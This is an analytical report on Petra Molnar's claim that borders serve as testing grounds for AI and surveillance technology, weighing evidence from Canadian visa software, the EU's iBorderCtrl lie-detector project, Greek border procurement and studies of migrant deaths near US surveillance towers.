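# Petra Molnar on borders as a testing ground for AI and surveillance

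## Molnar's claim and where it comes from

Petra Molnar is a lawyer and anthropologist who studies the technology that states use to control migration. Her central claim is that borders serve as a testing ground where states and companies try new and risky technologies on people crossing them, under weak oversight, before wider use. These technologies include software that sorts visa applications, drones, watchtowers and fingerprint databases. Molnar has made this case since 2018 in two long reports, two books and many essays and interviews.

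Molnar, a former classical musician, began working in migrant justice in 2008 as a settlement worker and community organiser, according to her contributor biography at Tech Policy Press. She is now associate director of the Refugee Law Lab at York University in Toronto, where she runs the Migration and Technology Monitor, a collective of journalists, academics, film-makers and civil-society groups. The lab describes the monitor as "a living and growing archive" of work on the subject. In a 2024 Texas Observer interview, *'Tech Doesn't Just Stay at the Border'*, Molnar described the fieldwork behind her book *The Walls Have Eyes*. She started in Canada and went on to Greece, where she lived for three years, then to the Polish-Belarusian border, the Kenya-Somalia border, the occupied Palestinian territories and southern Arizona, where she worked with search-and-rescue groups.

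A few of Molnar's terms recur throughout this report. "People on the move" covers refugees, asylum seekers and other migrants. Molnar chose this term in *Technological Testing Grounds* (2020) because the legal categories blur in practice, though she grants that refugees face particular dangers. Automated decision-making is software that assists or replaces an official's judgment. It can be anything from a short list of fixed rules to a neural network. Biometrics means identification by bodily features such as fingerprints, irises or faces. Discretion is an official's legal freedom to choose among outcomes, with limited review by courts, so two officers can reach opposite decisions on the same file. "Racialized" means treated as belonging to a racial group, with the disadvantages that follow; the term emphasizes that others impose this treatment. Techno-solutionism is the habit of treating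 a political or social problem as one that technology can fix.

### From a warning to an accusation

The laboratory image comes from *Bots at the Gate* (Gill and Molnar, 2018), a report on the Canadian government's use of automated decision-making in immigration. Lex Gill and Molnar wrote it for the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, which studies technology and human rights, and the International Human Rights Program at the university's law faculty. They worked from documents, mainly public statements, policies and drafts. The two bodies had filed 27 access-to-information requests in February 2018 and were still waiting for answers when the report came out that September.

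The warning about Canada's use of AI in immigration was conditional. The International Human Rights Program's press release, *Canada's Adoption of AI in Immigration Raises Serious Rights Implications* (2018), said the government's use of these tools "threatens to create a laboratory for high-risk experiments". In a newspaper article excerpted by the Citizen Lab, Molnar and the Lab's director, Ron Deibert, used the same phrase with the qualification "without proper oversight". One of the seven recommendations asked Ottawa for a public method of deciding which administrative processes suit the experimental use of automation, which presumes that some do. Molnar's slide deck from the same project, *A Human Rights Analysis of Automated Decision Making*, listed possible benefits, including shorter delays and decisions that are more consistent and easier to explain.

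Two years later, Molnar made the claim without the condition in *Technological Testing Grounds*, which she wrote as a fellow at European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups. Her focus had moved from Canada to Brussels and Greece. She now described the "legal black holes" around migration technology as "very deliberate", arguing that states create them so they can run experiments that would not be allowed in other settings. She called on states to give up automated migration technologies unless and until their effect on human rights had been independently assessed, with the burden of proof on governments and developers. She still accepted that the tools might speed up decisions.

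*The Walls Have Eyes* (2024) extended the argument to more of the world's borders and presented it to general readers. In a passage that the political theorist Natasha Saunders quotes in *Book Review*, Molnar repeats the point about deliberate gaps, writing that borderlands permit experiments that nobody could have "tested out on citizens". Her academic book *Border Necrotechnics* (2026) uses its title as a name for the automated systems, databases and surveillance through which states and firms expose migrants to death, deportation or endless monitoring. In *The Racial Necrotechnics That Lead to Death By Design at Automated Borders* (2026), which presents the book to a policy audience, Molnar writes that the system behind these deaths is "actually working as designed". She proposes reforms, including a moratorium on technologies that breach human rights principles, but expects reform to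 fail unless it also challenges the logic of border control.

Molnar's claim has grown stronger over eight years, and the stronger versions need more proof. Anyone can check whether a safeguard is missing by reading the law, but showing that somebody left it out on purpose requires evidence of what officials or firms wanted. Molnar usually infers that intent from imbalances of power. In an essay for the Goethe-Institut's *AI Surveillance*, she calls the gap in the rules intentional and gives the "huge power imbalances" in migration and at borders as the reason. Those imbalances would explain how lawmakers could get away with leaving a gap, but they don't establish that lawmakers meant to leave one.

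### Four linked claims

The thesis breaks down into four claims, and the Texas Observer interview contains all of them in Molnar's own words.

1. **Weak accountability attracts trials.** Border law is opaque and leaves officers wide discretion, and the people affected can rarely object, so agencies can try things there that would meet resistance elsewhere.
2. **Companies and states supply the trials.** They share an interest in new border technology, which Molnar, following other writers, calls the border-industrial complex, and they decide what to build. Molnar's evidence for this is partly what nobody builds: firms develop lie detectors to use on travellers, and no one offers software to catch racist border guards.
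3. **Racialized and marginalized people bear the harm.** The errors, the surveillance and the physical danger fall on those with the fewest means of redress.
4. **The technology then spreads.** Once people have grown used to a tool at the border, police and other agencies take it up.

Each of these claims could be true without the next. A visa-sorting program might exist because oversight is weak and treat applicants unfairly, yet never be used outside the immigration department. The meaning of the claim about spread has also changed. In 2018, the International Human Rights Program's *Excerpts from "Bots at the Gate"* used the phrase "Technology travels" to mean that one country's choice of software sets an example for other countries. By 2024 Molnar mainly meant that technology moves inland, from the border to the city street. These two kinds of spread need separate evidence.

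### What "laboratory" can mean

Strictly speaking, a laboratory trial follows a protocol. Researchers write down beforehand what will happen to whom, keep other conditions steady and measure a result. Governments and development agencies sometimes run such trials on poor people, and having a protocol does not guarantee that those people are treated decently. *Experimental politics in a future of global crises*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), describes how World Bank economists ran a randomized trial in low-income settlements in Nairobi to find the best way to make tenants pay for water. The trial cut off the water supply to thousands of people.

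In a looser sense, a testing ground is a place where an agency first uses a new tool on real cases under weak rules, with no obligation to show that the tool works or to compensate the people it fails. The term can also mean a showcase, where a seller wants a reference to show the next buyer. Narita (2025), in a review for the journal *Refuge*, finds this sense in Molnar's 2024 book, in which developers use border zones to market their tools as "battle tested". Rhys Machold's *Reconsidering the laboratory thesis* (2018) had already examined how critics apply the same metaphor to Palestine and Israel. Molnar has recently extended the showcase idea, warning in an essay quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Ghost Sharks, Robo-Dogs, and the Theater of Border Technologies* (2026) that spectacular machines can draw attention away from visa algorithms and biometric registration, which she considers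 equally harmful.

Molnar's claim mostly requires only that technology be used first at borders, under weak rules. Her sentence about black holes concerns what the law allows, and it would hold even if nobody measured anything. Her examples fit that reading. She called the border "a perfect laboratory" while discussing CBP One, a phone app with facial recognition that people at the US-Mexico border had to use to book appointments. The app had by then been in regular service for some years. Some of her European cases were pilots in the ordinary sense, such as iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project on automated lie detection, but outsiders could not judge how well they were controlled. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital-rights group, asked the EU authorities in December 2019 for ethics reviews and technical specifications of several pilots, and Molnar reported a year later that most of the documents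 were still confidential.

Weak rules at the border don't by themselves explain how a tool would spread elsewhere. Molnar also appeals to salesmanship and habit, either of which could spread it. Habit could do so because people may stop noticing a device they have seen often enough.

This reading of "laboratory" is harder to support because "first" and "weak" are comparisons. To show that borders are a testing ground, one has to show that a tool reached the border before it reached other places, or that it arrived under looser rules than a tax office or welfare agency would have faced. Molnar seldom makes that comparison, and a few of her own examples count against the claim. Securus, an American prison telephone company, took voiceprints from prisoners before it moved into immigration detention. Detained migrants were a second market, though they may have suffered no less for it.

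### Experiments without protocol

Claudia Aradau, a scholar of borders and security, centres her account on the missing protocol. In *Experimentality, Surplus Data and the Politics of Debilitation in Borderzones*, Aradau (2022) takes the word "experimentality" from anthropologists who studied the worldwide spread of clinical trials. A drug trial has rules about who may take part, what counts as success and when to stop. Aradau argues that authorities in borderzones govern by experiment without such rules. They introduce an ordinary digital device into people's lives, and social relations break down and re-form around it. Aradau calls these "experiments without protocol", a phrase she credits to a colleague, Sarah Perret.

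The leading example is Greece's use of Skype. From the mid-2010s, Greece required many asylum seekers on the mainland to pre-register by calling the state's Asylum Service on Skype before they could lodge a claim. *If you arrived in Greece before the 20th March 2016*, from the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), told people who had missed an earlier registration to apply by contacting the service through the app. *Skype guidelines*, from the aid group FORGE for humanity, told healthy young men that they needed an internet connection and a device with a camera, that the only other route was to hand themselves in to the police, and that without the call they would get no appointment and no papers. In April 2022 the Greek Ministry of Migration and Asylum (2022) was still publishing a timetable for sixteen languages, each with its own days and hours, and warning that people who called at other times might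 not be able to register their request that day. Greece now takes bookings through an online form on gov.gr.

Aradau finds that the device changed the form of people's insecurity without relieving it, and left them worn down and no closer to asylum, which Aradau calls "debilitation". The calls also produced what the article terms surplus data. Greek officials used what callers told them, and the same calls generated data of commercial value to the platform.

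The Greek case strongly supports Molnar on accountability, because a European state made access to a legal right depend on a consumer app for years. Its support is much weaker on novelty and spread. The general public had been using Skype long before any asylum seeker had to, so only the use was new in Greece, and the tool had spread towards the border.

### What the fieldwork can show

Molnar's own evidence is mainly testimony. The 2020 report drew on interviews with over 40 people on the move, in Brussels and several places in Greece. It also used desk research and 35 other meetings and interviews with civil society organisations, officials, companies and academics. The pandemic delayed in-person work until that summer.

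Testimony of this kind is useful for showing what a known system does to a person. Negasi, a young Ethiopian whose name Molnar changed, told her that Belgian police found him sleeping in a park and forced him to give his fingerprints. The prints matched an entry in Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, because he had earlier applied in Germany. He spent 30 days in jail and Belgium sent him back. His account covers every step from the scanner to the deportation, and he says he was beaten in the process, which no technical manual would have recorded.

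The interviews are less useful for understanding systems that people can't see. The best-known line in the report, "Their computers hate us too", comes from a Brussels squat where a group was discussing lie detectors and drones. Molnar notes that many in that community did not know which technologies they had encountered on their journeys. The remark is evidence of how a threatened group regards border technology, but not of whether a particular program discriminates. Some seventy-five conversations with no comparison group also can't establish an error rate or show that agencies try tools on migrants sooner than on citizens.

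Reviewers have praised *The Walls Have Eyes*. Narita credits Molnar with "the ferocity of a well-seasoned journalist" and a lawyer's analytical mind, and Saunders thinks Molnar explains very well why techno-solutionism at borders is cause for alarm. Saunders notes that the book does not explain in detail how each technology works, but thinks it would be unreasonable to expect this because claims of national security and intellectual property keep the workings secret.

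That is a fair defence of Molnar, though it doesn't fill the gap in the evidence. Secrecy supports the claim that accountability is weak, but it also removes the records that would show what a given system does. Molnar sometimes uses a thought experiment in place of those records. García-Montes (2025), in *Molnar's The Walls Have Eyes*, retells one. A client of Molnar's from the Caribbean, who had been shot at from a car, lost his case in Canada after he could not recall details such as whether the car was grey or white. Molnar argues, perhaps rightly, that an automated lie detector would have dismissed him sooner than a human did, but no machine examined him.

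García-Montes adds that Molnar had little access to the people who make and run these systems, and that work across so many sites can lose the depth that years at one site would give. The US government released some of the missing records, thousands of pages of technical documents on CBP One, after the book had gone to press.

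## Why new systems are tried at borders

According to Molnar, agencies can try new systems on people who cross borders partly because officers have discretion and the systems' workings are secret. Private development also helps, because it lets an agency and its supplier each blame the other when something goes wrong. In her 2020 report, she described the legal space around these tools as "full of discretionary decision-making, privatized development, and uncertain legal ramifications".

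### Discretion and Canada's visa software

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), began sorting visitor-visa applications with machine learning in 2018. It started with applicants from China and India, and in 2022 extended the sorting to everyone applying from abroad. The department derived the sorting rules partly from its officers' past decisions. The software puts each file into a tier by how simple it looks. It can approve eligibility by itself for the simplest files, and an officer then checks only for a bar to entry such as a criminal record. The software cannot refuse anyone, and all other files go to an officer for a full decision.

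Chinook, a cruder tool from the same year, runs on Microsoft Excel. It shows an officer the details of many applications in rows and offers standard wording for refusals. IRCC says Chinook contains no AI and makes no decisions. Immigration lawyers worry that officers may pay less attention to each application, since the spreadsheet layout and ready-made wording make it easy to refuse people quickly.

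A refused applicant can ask the Federal Court for permission to challenge the decision. The judge reviews whether the refusal was reasonable, given the officer's reasons and the file, rather than deciding the application afresh. Canadian courts also hold that visa officers owe applicants only modest procedural fairness, so the reasons can be a few lines long. Software can influence a refusal without being mentioned in those lines. The officer may have expected problems with the application because of its tier, or picked a stock sentence that roughly fitted. An applicant who wins usually gets a new decision from another officer, who may well use the same tools.

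The Federal Court considered Chinook in *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), in which an applicant for a work permit argued that the software had tainted the refusal. The judge found that an officer had made the decision, and held that it should be judged on its reasonableness whether or not AI had played a part. The judge wrote that any other approach would "elevate process over substance". Tao (2025) disagrees in *Fair Process*, a master's thesis in law, arguing that if judges don't understand how the department reached a decision, they can't properly review the fairness of the procedure, and their review of the result suffers too.

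The government does have safeguards. Since 2019 a federal directive has required departments to publish an impact assessment for automated decision systems, to tell people when a system is being used, and to keep a human in charge of the decisions with the most serious effects. The Treasury Board, which oversees the directive, revised it in June 2025 and gave departments a year to bring existing systems into compliance. In November 2025 the government released its first public register of AI systems, with more than 400 entries.

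These rules cover all federal departments, so visa software was under the same directive as a program for paying benefits. That counts against the idea that Canada ran its trials in a legal void. Tao objects that the directive is internal policy, while the immigration statute broadly permits automation and has few other provisions on it. Molnar's argument about discretion holds for Canada in a narrower form, because immigration applicants are in a particularly weak position. They are often abroad, get little explanation for decisions and face courts that tend to defer to officials.

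### Secrecy and the lie detector

Border agencies had tried automated lie detection before the EU's iBorderCtrl project. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) mentions a 2011 trial in which the UK Border Agency used facial and thermal analysis at the immigration desk. Researchers also tested an eye-tracking system called AVATAR on the southern US border, and an early version of it with European border guards. Little is known about the results of these trials.

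iBorderCtrl ran from September 2016 to August 2019. It cost €4,501,877.50, all of it from the EU, according to AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl*. The partners included Manchester Metropolitan University, the Hungarian police and the Latvian and Polish border guards. The design had two stages. Non-EU travellers would register from home and answer an animated border guard's questions in front of a webcam, while software scored their faces for signs of lying. At the land border, an officer with a portable unit would then see a risk rating that combined this score with checks on documents, biometrics and other data.

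For each one-second segment of video, the lie detector recorded 38 features, including the person's gender, blinks of the left eye, reddening of the face and turns of the head. A neural network then classified the segment as truthful or deceptive. The developers trained and tested the network on 32 people playing roles. The "deceptive" participants got a false identity and a short life story, and packed a suitcase containing soap powder in place of drugs. Everyone answered 13 questions. The developers reported 73.66% accuracy on deception and 75.55% on truthfulness for people whose videos were not used in training.

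The interviews produced 86,586 data points, which sounds like a lot, but they came from 32 faces, 22 of them male and 22 white European. The liars were also acting, in a laboratory, with little to lose. Even if the accuracy carried over to a real crossing, the detector would do badly there, because most travellers tell the truth. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 travellers are lying and that the detector is right 75% of the time about liars and honest people alike:

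| | Flagged as lying | Cleared | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Honest | 2,475 | 7,425 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,550 | 7,450 | 10,000 |

Only about 3% of the flagged travellers are lying. That is three times the rate among travellers in general, so the flag carries some information, but guards would question 33 honest people for every liar they caught and would let 25 liars through. The detector would need to be 99% accurate for half of the flagged travellers to be liars. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also conclude, from a Bayesian analysis, that the system was very unlikely to work in practice. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) reports that software now does much better than human interviewers, but that is a far lower standard than 99% accuracy.

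The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after the system flags someone. In iBorderCtrl, the lie score was one input among several, and an officer still made the decision. A few more questions are a nuisance to a tourist but could be much worse for someone whose claim to protection depends on being believed.

*AI-controlled checks to boost security* (2019) announced six months of trials at four crossing points in Greece, Latvia and Hungary. The project's final report, CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, says that the work "validated the basic concept". But Patrick Breyer, a German politician who sued over the project, asked the European Commission about the results when he was a member of the European Parliament. According to his *Transparency lawsuit against secret EU surveillance research*, the Commission told him that the project had not checked what share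 of people the software classed as liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often about some groups. The project received three years of public funding but published no error rate from the border. Aradau's phrase "experiments without protocol" describes it well.

Breyer had asked the EU's Research Executive Agency for the project's ethics report, legal assessment and results. The agency released some documents in part and withheld the rest to protect the partners' commercial interests. According to Breyer, the agency's lawyer told the court that "democratic control of research funding is not necessary" because the technology was not yet in use.

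In December 2021, the General Court ruled partly in favour of each side. According to a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the agency had failed to examine part of the request and had withheld general information that revealed nothing about the partners' own designs. A "confidential" label was not enough to justify a refusal. But the agency could withhold the assessments specific to iBorderCtrl, because Breyer had not shown an overriding public interest in releasing them. EDRi's *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments* presented the ruling as support for democratic oversight. Breyer called it a partial success and appealed.

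Breyer lost the appeal in September 2023 and did not get the documents, though the higher court criticised some of the General Court's reasoning. The General Court had noted that the partners had a duty to respect fundamental rights. *Breyer Case*, by the law firm De Bandt, explains the higher court's answer: having this duty doesn't prove the partners complied with it, so it can't justify refusing documents that would let people check. This answer helps future applicants.

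The case shows that secrecy can shield a border trial from scrutiny. But the court applied general rules on commercial confidentiality and EU research grants, which would also cover a project on crop sensors, so the case doesn't show that borders are special in this respect. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik report that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tested a voice-based lie detector for three years, spent £2.4 million and concluded that it was not useful. That department deals with benefit claimants, most of them residents rather than people crossing a border. Agencies seem willing to try lie detectors on people who depend on them for something, at a border or elsewhere.

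### Private supply and Greece

Greece has the largest allocation of any member state from the EU's border fund, and over €1.5 billion in EU home-affairs money for 2021–2027. *Greece a testing ground for smart surveillance technologies* (2025), an investigation by the Greek outlet Solomon with partners in three other countries, traces that money to suppliers. Along the Evros, the land border with Turkey, Greece has built a system of fences, long-range cameras, thermal sensors, drones and command centres. The construction company GEK Terna helped extend the fence, and Space Hellas led an expansion of the surveillance system. A €35.4 million programme called E-Surveillance will extend the same model to the borders with North Macedonia and Albania, where it is meant to stop people leaving Greece for northern Europe.

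Research projects supply this market. The EU-funded project ROBORDER set out to build a "fully-functional autonomous border surveillance system" from unmanned vehicles. According to AlgorithmWatch's *ROBORDER*, the project built on swarm systems from earlier projects and passed its own results to REACTION, which Greece's migration ministry coordinates with money from the EU border fund. REACTION also promises a "fully functional" surveillance platform. Projects can build on earlier results in this way without anyone having to show that the previous system worked at a border.

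The Greek evidence only partly supports Molnar's claim that the private sector sets the agenda. Solomon reports that Airbus, Thales, Leonardo and Indra lobbied for a single European security market and then won many of the contracts. But the accounts of Greek officials in its investigation suggest that politicians decided what they wanted and companies competed to sell it to them. Theofanis Papadopoulos, who heads the Greek authority that manages the EU funds, says the EU is "set on the idea of imposing AI in border management" and writes its funding calls accordingly. Other officials describe German pressure to keep refugees from moving north.

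Civipol, a French consultancy, is a better example of a supplier shaping policy. Akkerman (2021), in *Financing Border Wars*, recounts that Civipol wrote a study of Europe's sea borders for the Commission in 2003 and that the Commission adopted its main recommendations the same year. Between 2015 and 2017, Civipol was the fourth-largest recipient of money from the EU's trust fund for Africa. The French state co-owns Civipol with several arms companies, so even here it is hard to separate the state from the industry. Molnar calls this overlap the border-industrial complex, a term that comes from the journalist Todd Miller and others.

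The overlap also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. Greece's coast guard told Solomon that it operates no AI systems but uses EU-provided "electronic platforms which have an AI mechanism", which it would not name. In 2025 Frontex, the EU border agency, tested drones from the American company Shield AI for 60 days on the Bulgarian-Turkish border. Frontex said the pilot had comprehensive safeguards for fundamental rights, while Shield AI declined to answer questions about costs or data. Another EU project, NESTOR, had an ethics board made up mostly of its own partners. Greece's state-affiliated Center for Security Studies, which had also been a partner in iBorderCtrl, chaired the board.

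In these exchanges, responsibility gets lost mainly between public bodies. Athens points to Brussels, and Brussels points to research rules and project partners. Molnar's argument would lead one to expect agencies and vendors to blame each other, but none of them does so here. The result is much the same for a person whom a drone has located, but a law aimed only at companies would miss most of the problem.

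### The $68 billion industry

To show how much money is involved, Molnar cites forecasts that the border industry would reach "around $68 billion by 2025", in a text published by the Transnational Institute, a research and campaign organisation. The number almost certainly comes from Akkerman's report for the same institute, which gives $65–68 billion. Akkerman cites two market-research items from 2019, one of which has $67.81 billion in its headline. So the figure goes back to six-year forecasts by companies that sell market reports.

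That figure was probably too high. World Border Security Congress' *Market Information* puts the market at $52–54 billion in 2025, and the organizers of an industry event have no reason to understate it. But the estimates vary too much for any of them to be very reliable. GII Research's *Border Security System Market* gives $65.74 billion for 2025, while its *Border Security Market* gives $29.43 billion. Akkerman himself, writing for the Migration Policy Institute in 2023, called global spending "impossible to accurately measure".

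Public budgets are firmer evidence, and they support Molnar's point that spending is large and growing. The EU's border fund has €6.7 billion for 2021–2027. For 2028–2034, the Commission has proposed tripling all home-affairs spending to €81 billion, including €15.4 billion for border management and €11.9 billion for Frontex. The US budget law of July 2025 set aside $46.5 billion for border barriers over several years, and about $6 billion for border technology. Most of the US money is therefore for physical barriers, and the market forecasts also count patrol boats and helicopters, so a rising total is a poor measure of how much agencies spend on untested software.

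### Whether the gaps are deliberate

iBorderCtrl provides some evidence of intent for Molnar's claim that the legal gaps are "very deliberate". Breyer obtained the full text of the project's communications plan, which the EU had released with passages blacked out. The plan acknowledged that "a statutory legal basis will be required" before border guards could use the lie detector, and proposed approaching members of parliament, the Commission and border authorities to encourage such reforms. The partners, in other words, knew that the law stood in their way and planned to spend public money on getting it changed. That is deliberate enough, but the intention was the developers', and what they faced was a legal obstacle and not a gap. The Commission went on to fund a follow-up project with €8 million, according to *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021).

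The Commission told Solomon that research pilots remain outside the full legal framework for deployed systems. Niovi Vavoula, a professor of cyber policy at the University of Luxembourg, argues that a trial on real people at a working border is no longer pure research and shouldn't get research exceptions. The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly supports her view, because its exemption for research and testing before a product reaches the market does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

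In a December 2023 article for Just Security, Molnar argued that the EU's AI Act falls short at borders because lawmakers declined to ban tools such as automated risk assessments and lie detectors there. She is right that the Act doesn't ban lie detectors at borders. It forbids employers and schools to infer people's emotions with AI, except for medical or safety reasons, but lets migration authorities use AI "polygraphs or similar tools" if they meet the duties for high-risk systems. Authorities must register these systems, but in a part of the EU database that the public can't see. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027. The EU's large migration databases have until the end of 2030 to comply.

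Lawmakers wrote these exceptions into the Act deliberately. The Act is weaker evidence that they wanted room to experiment on migrants, because the police also get the hidden register and permission to use lie detectors. The exceptions separate authorities with coercive powers from everyone else, so they also affect citizens whom the police question.

Regulators have also penalized a border authority at least once. In 2024 the Greek data protection authority fined the migration ministry €175,000, a record for a public body in the country, for deploying two systems in refugee camps without proper safeguards. Centaur uses cameras and motion analysis, and Hyperion controls entry with fingerprints and identity cards. The companies ESA Security and Byte delivered them with EU money. The regulator applied ordinary data protection law, which already covered the camps. But the fine equals about half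 a percent of the E-Surveillance budget, and it came after Solomon's journalists had reported on the systems and the ministry had put both into camps where people were living.

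## Technology as the answer to migration, and who is harmed

Molnar's critique of techno-solutionism begins with how agencies define the problem. An agency that buys a lie detector for its border posts has already decided that the problem is lying travellers. The machine scores travellers, so officials count travellers' lies but not border officers' mistakes. In her 2020 report, Molnar contrasted "catching liars at the border" with "catching racist border guards". She also asked why governments were keener to deport people faster than to find the applications they had wrongly refused. Much the same software could do either job. For example, an audit program might compare how often different officers refuse similar files and send unusual results to a reviewer.

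In Computer Weekly's *Petra Molnar, author of ‘The walls have eyes’*, Molnar suggests using drones for rescue at sea and asks, only half joking, why AI can't help people with their forms. She blames the burden of proof for the lack of such tools. Unlike criminal defendants, who are presumed innocent, asylum seekers have to prove a right to protection, so officials start from suspicion and look for tools that suit it. In *A $10 Million Scarecrow* (2021), the geographer Geoffrey Boyce similarly criticizes contractors who assume that the border "can be approached like an engineering problem".

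The critique explains well why agencies measure what they do, but it is weaker on where their priorities come from. Governments wanted to keep people out long before lie detectors were available to them. Molnar acknowledges this in the Weizenbaum Institute's *AI and Surveillance at the Border* (2024), saying that states first want to exclude people and companies then shape how they do it. Her examples also suggest that she objects to the purpose more than to the software. An audit of border guards would make errors too, and a wrongly flagged guard would want the same safeguards as a traveller.

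### The case for the tools

Officials at US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that includes the Border Patrol, call AI a "force multiplier" for their agents, according to a Pulitzer Center article. Cameras on towers and drones alert agents when they detect a person or vehicle. Other programs screen cargo and look for suspicious identities. In one case, the software flagged the crossing history of a car in Southern California, and a closer inspection found 75 kilos of drugs. CBP also says it judges its surveillance towers partly by whether they keep agents safe.

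The other main argument for border technology is that it helps rescue people. A CBP spokesperson told The American Prospect (2025) that "preventing the loss of life is core to our mission". The agency says the Border Patrol rescued roughly 5,000 people on the south-western border in the year to September 2020. Type Investigations' *911 on the border* (2024) describes a rescue beacon with blue lights, a motion-sensing camera and a button to call for help. Molnar told Computer Weekly that border technology is "always weaponised". The beacon is a counterexample, but an imperfect one, because the people who answer the call also arrest border crossers, so calling for help means getting caught.

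Molnar more readily accepts the argument that technology can speed up decisions. In her 2020 report, she concedes that the tools may "shorten delays", and she told the Weizenbaum Institute that she knows from practising refugee law in Canada how long and opaque the process is. She calls faster software a "Band-Aid" on a broken system. That reply is about priorities and doesn't settle whether quicker decisions leave applicants better or worse off, and delay itself harms families waiting to reunite.

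### Unequal error and wrongful accusation

Molnar's main example of unequal error is CBP One, the appointment app. She told the Texas Observer that people had documented "its discriminatory effects on people with darker skin", and that it crashed phones. A crash can affect anyone with an old phone, whereas a face check that fails more often on dark skin particularly disadvantages Black asylum seekers. Demonstrating that bias would require comparing rejection rates by skin tone on similar phones and in similar light, and Molnar gives no rates. Her claim is plausible, because researchers have found this bias in other face-recognition software, but for CBP One she refers only in general terms to other people's reports. While the app was in use, a failed photograph could prevent someone from getting an appointment to seek asylum. The Trump administration ended the appointments in January 2025.

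Molnar's 2020 report uses a British case as its example of wrongful accusation, but the number it gives is wrong. In 2014 the BBC exposed organised cheating in an English test that foreign students took for their visas. The Home Office turned to ETS, the American company that ran the test. ETS used voice-recognition software to search its recordings for voices that appeared in several tests, which suggested that a stand-in had sat them. Staff then listened to the matches. ETS classed 97% of the British tests from 2011 to 2014 as suspicious, and the Home Office cancelled visas on that basis.

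Molnar writes that 7,000 students "were wrongfully deported" because of a faulty algorithm. In 2019 the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found that the Home Office had forcibly removed about 2,500 people and that about 7,200 others had left the country without force. Nobody had established how many in either group were innocent of cheating on the test. About 3,600 people had won appeals, but judges can allow immigration appeals for reasons unrelated to cheating. Molnar gives nearly three times the number of forced removals and assumes that everyone removed was innocent.

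The affair is still good evidence for the more modest claim that a company's classification could be enough to end someone's studies. Many of the accused struggled to get the recordings they needed to clear their names, and the auditors criticised the Home Office for doing too little to protect students who had not cheated. But these students were already living in Britain, and people who listened to the recordings contributed to the mistakes.

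### The funnel effect in Arizona

Death is the gravest harm that Molnar attributes to border technology. Her argument relies on the funnel effect, in which migrants move to more dangerous terrain when easier routes are watched or closed. In the United States, the effect began in 1994, when the Border Patrol made it policy to concentrate on border cities such as El Paso, expecting the desert to deter people from crossing elsewhere. The Intercept (2023) reports an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths along the whole border over 25 years, and most researchers think the true number is considerably higher.

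Chambers, Boyce and colleagues (2021), in *Mortality, Surveillance and the Tertiary “Funnel Effect” on the U.S.-Mexico Border*, tested whether surveillance had pushed people further into the desert along one busy corridor in southern Arizona. GIJN's *Mapping Migration Deaths with GIS Modeling*, from a network of investigative journalists, explains how the lead researcher, Sam Chambers, went about it:

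1. He used a digital model of the land to work out which ground is visible from the surveillance towers.
2. He estimated how much energy a person burns crossing each part of the desert, from the slope, the terrain, and average body weight and walking speed. The formulas came from archaeology and military science.
3. He compared the energy cost of walking within sight of the towers with the cost of staying out of sight.
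4. He checked the results against the places where people had found human remains, before and after surveillance increased.

The team found a "significant correlation" between where the surveillance was, which routes people took and where remains turned up. People were walking longer and harder routes to avoid the towers. The team called this a third funnel effect, after earlier shifts that had moved crossings away from the towns. The Binational Migration Institute's *Migrant Deaths in Southern Arizona* (2021) dates the third era from 2006.

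A later study by Chambers, Boyce and colleagues (2023) examined 2,746 deaths in Arizona between 1990 and 2022 and found that exertion explained heat deaths better than air temperature did. This fits the idea that longer walks kill migrants, but it doesn't show why they walked further.

Deaths are hard to attribute to the towers because other border measures were introduced alongside them. According to *Border Walls and Death on the US–Mexico Border* (2024), deaths in southern Arizona rose substantially after the Secure Fence Act of 2006, which authorised fences, vehicle barriers, checkpoints, cameras and drones. By April 2009 the government had built about 613 miles of fencing and vehicle barriers. Any of these measures could send people on a detour. Comparing ground visible from the towers with hidden ground helps, because a fence gives nobody a reason to avoid a tower's line of sight, but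 hidden ground also tends to be rugged and far from roads. The study makes it likely that surveillance shifts routes towards danger, but it can't establish how many of the deaths the towers caused.

Molnar writes in her 2020 report that policies using surveillance technology "actually doubled migrant deaths", and in her Computer Weekly interview she speaks of a "near tripling" since the smart wall, a network of towers and sensors, was introduced. A correlation in one corridor isn't enough to support either figure. GIJN reports that the rate in southern Arizona rose from 220 deaths per 100,000 apprehensions in 2016 to 318 in 2020, an increase of about 45%. Even that increase is hard to interpret, because the rate is based on apprehensions rather than crossings, so it also rises if agents catch a smaller share of the people who cross.

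CBP disputes the connection. Its spokesman John Mennell told Undark, which published the article before GIJN did, that rough terrain is only one of many dangers on the journey, and that smugglers lead people into others, such as crowded houses with little food and water. But smuggling and surveillance can reinforce each other, since harder routes give people more reason to hire a smuggler.

### Deaths within range of the towers

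On 8 April 2024, the day before his 32nd birthday, José Morales Bernal crossed into New Mexico within range of three surveillance towers. Workers at a landfill noticed him before the Border Patrol did. He died of exposure, 360 feet from the nearest tower. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026) opens with his case. The article, written for MIT Technology Review, draws on the magazine's 15-month investigation with the Times of San Diego.

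The journalists compared the locations of nearly 4,000 deaths since 2015 with those of nearly 600 towers. More than 1,050 people had died within a tower's advertised range, according to *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026), a summary of the findings. Over 110 of them died near modern autonomous towers from the defence company Anduril. Most of the deaths were outside the towers' blind spots.

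Texas has no statewide database of migrant deaths, so the reporters asked sheriffs in 17 counties for records and got usable files from 14. They used satellite images to check that a tower was already standing when a person died, and consulted an Arizona medical examiner on estimating the time of death. *MIT Technology Review Investigation Maps Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) adds that about 800 towers are in use, 200 of which are not covered by the count, so it misses deaths near them.

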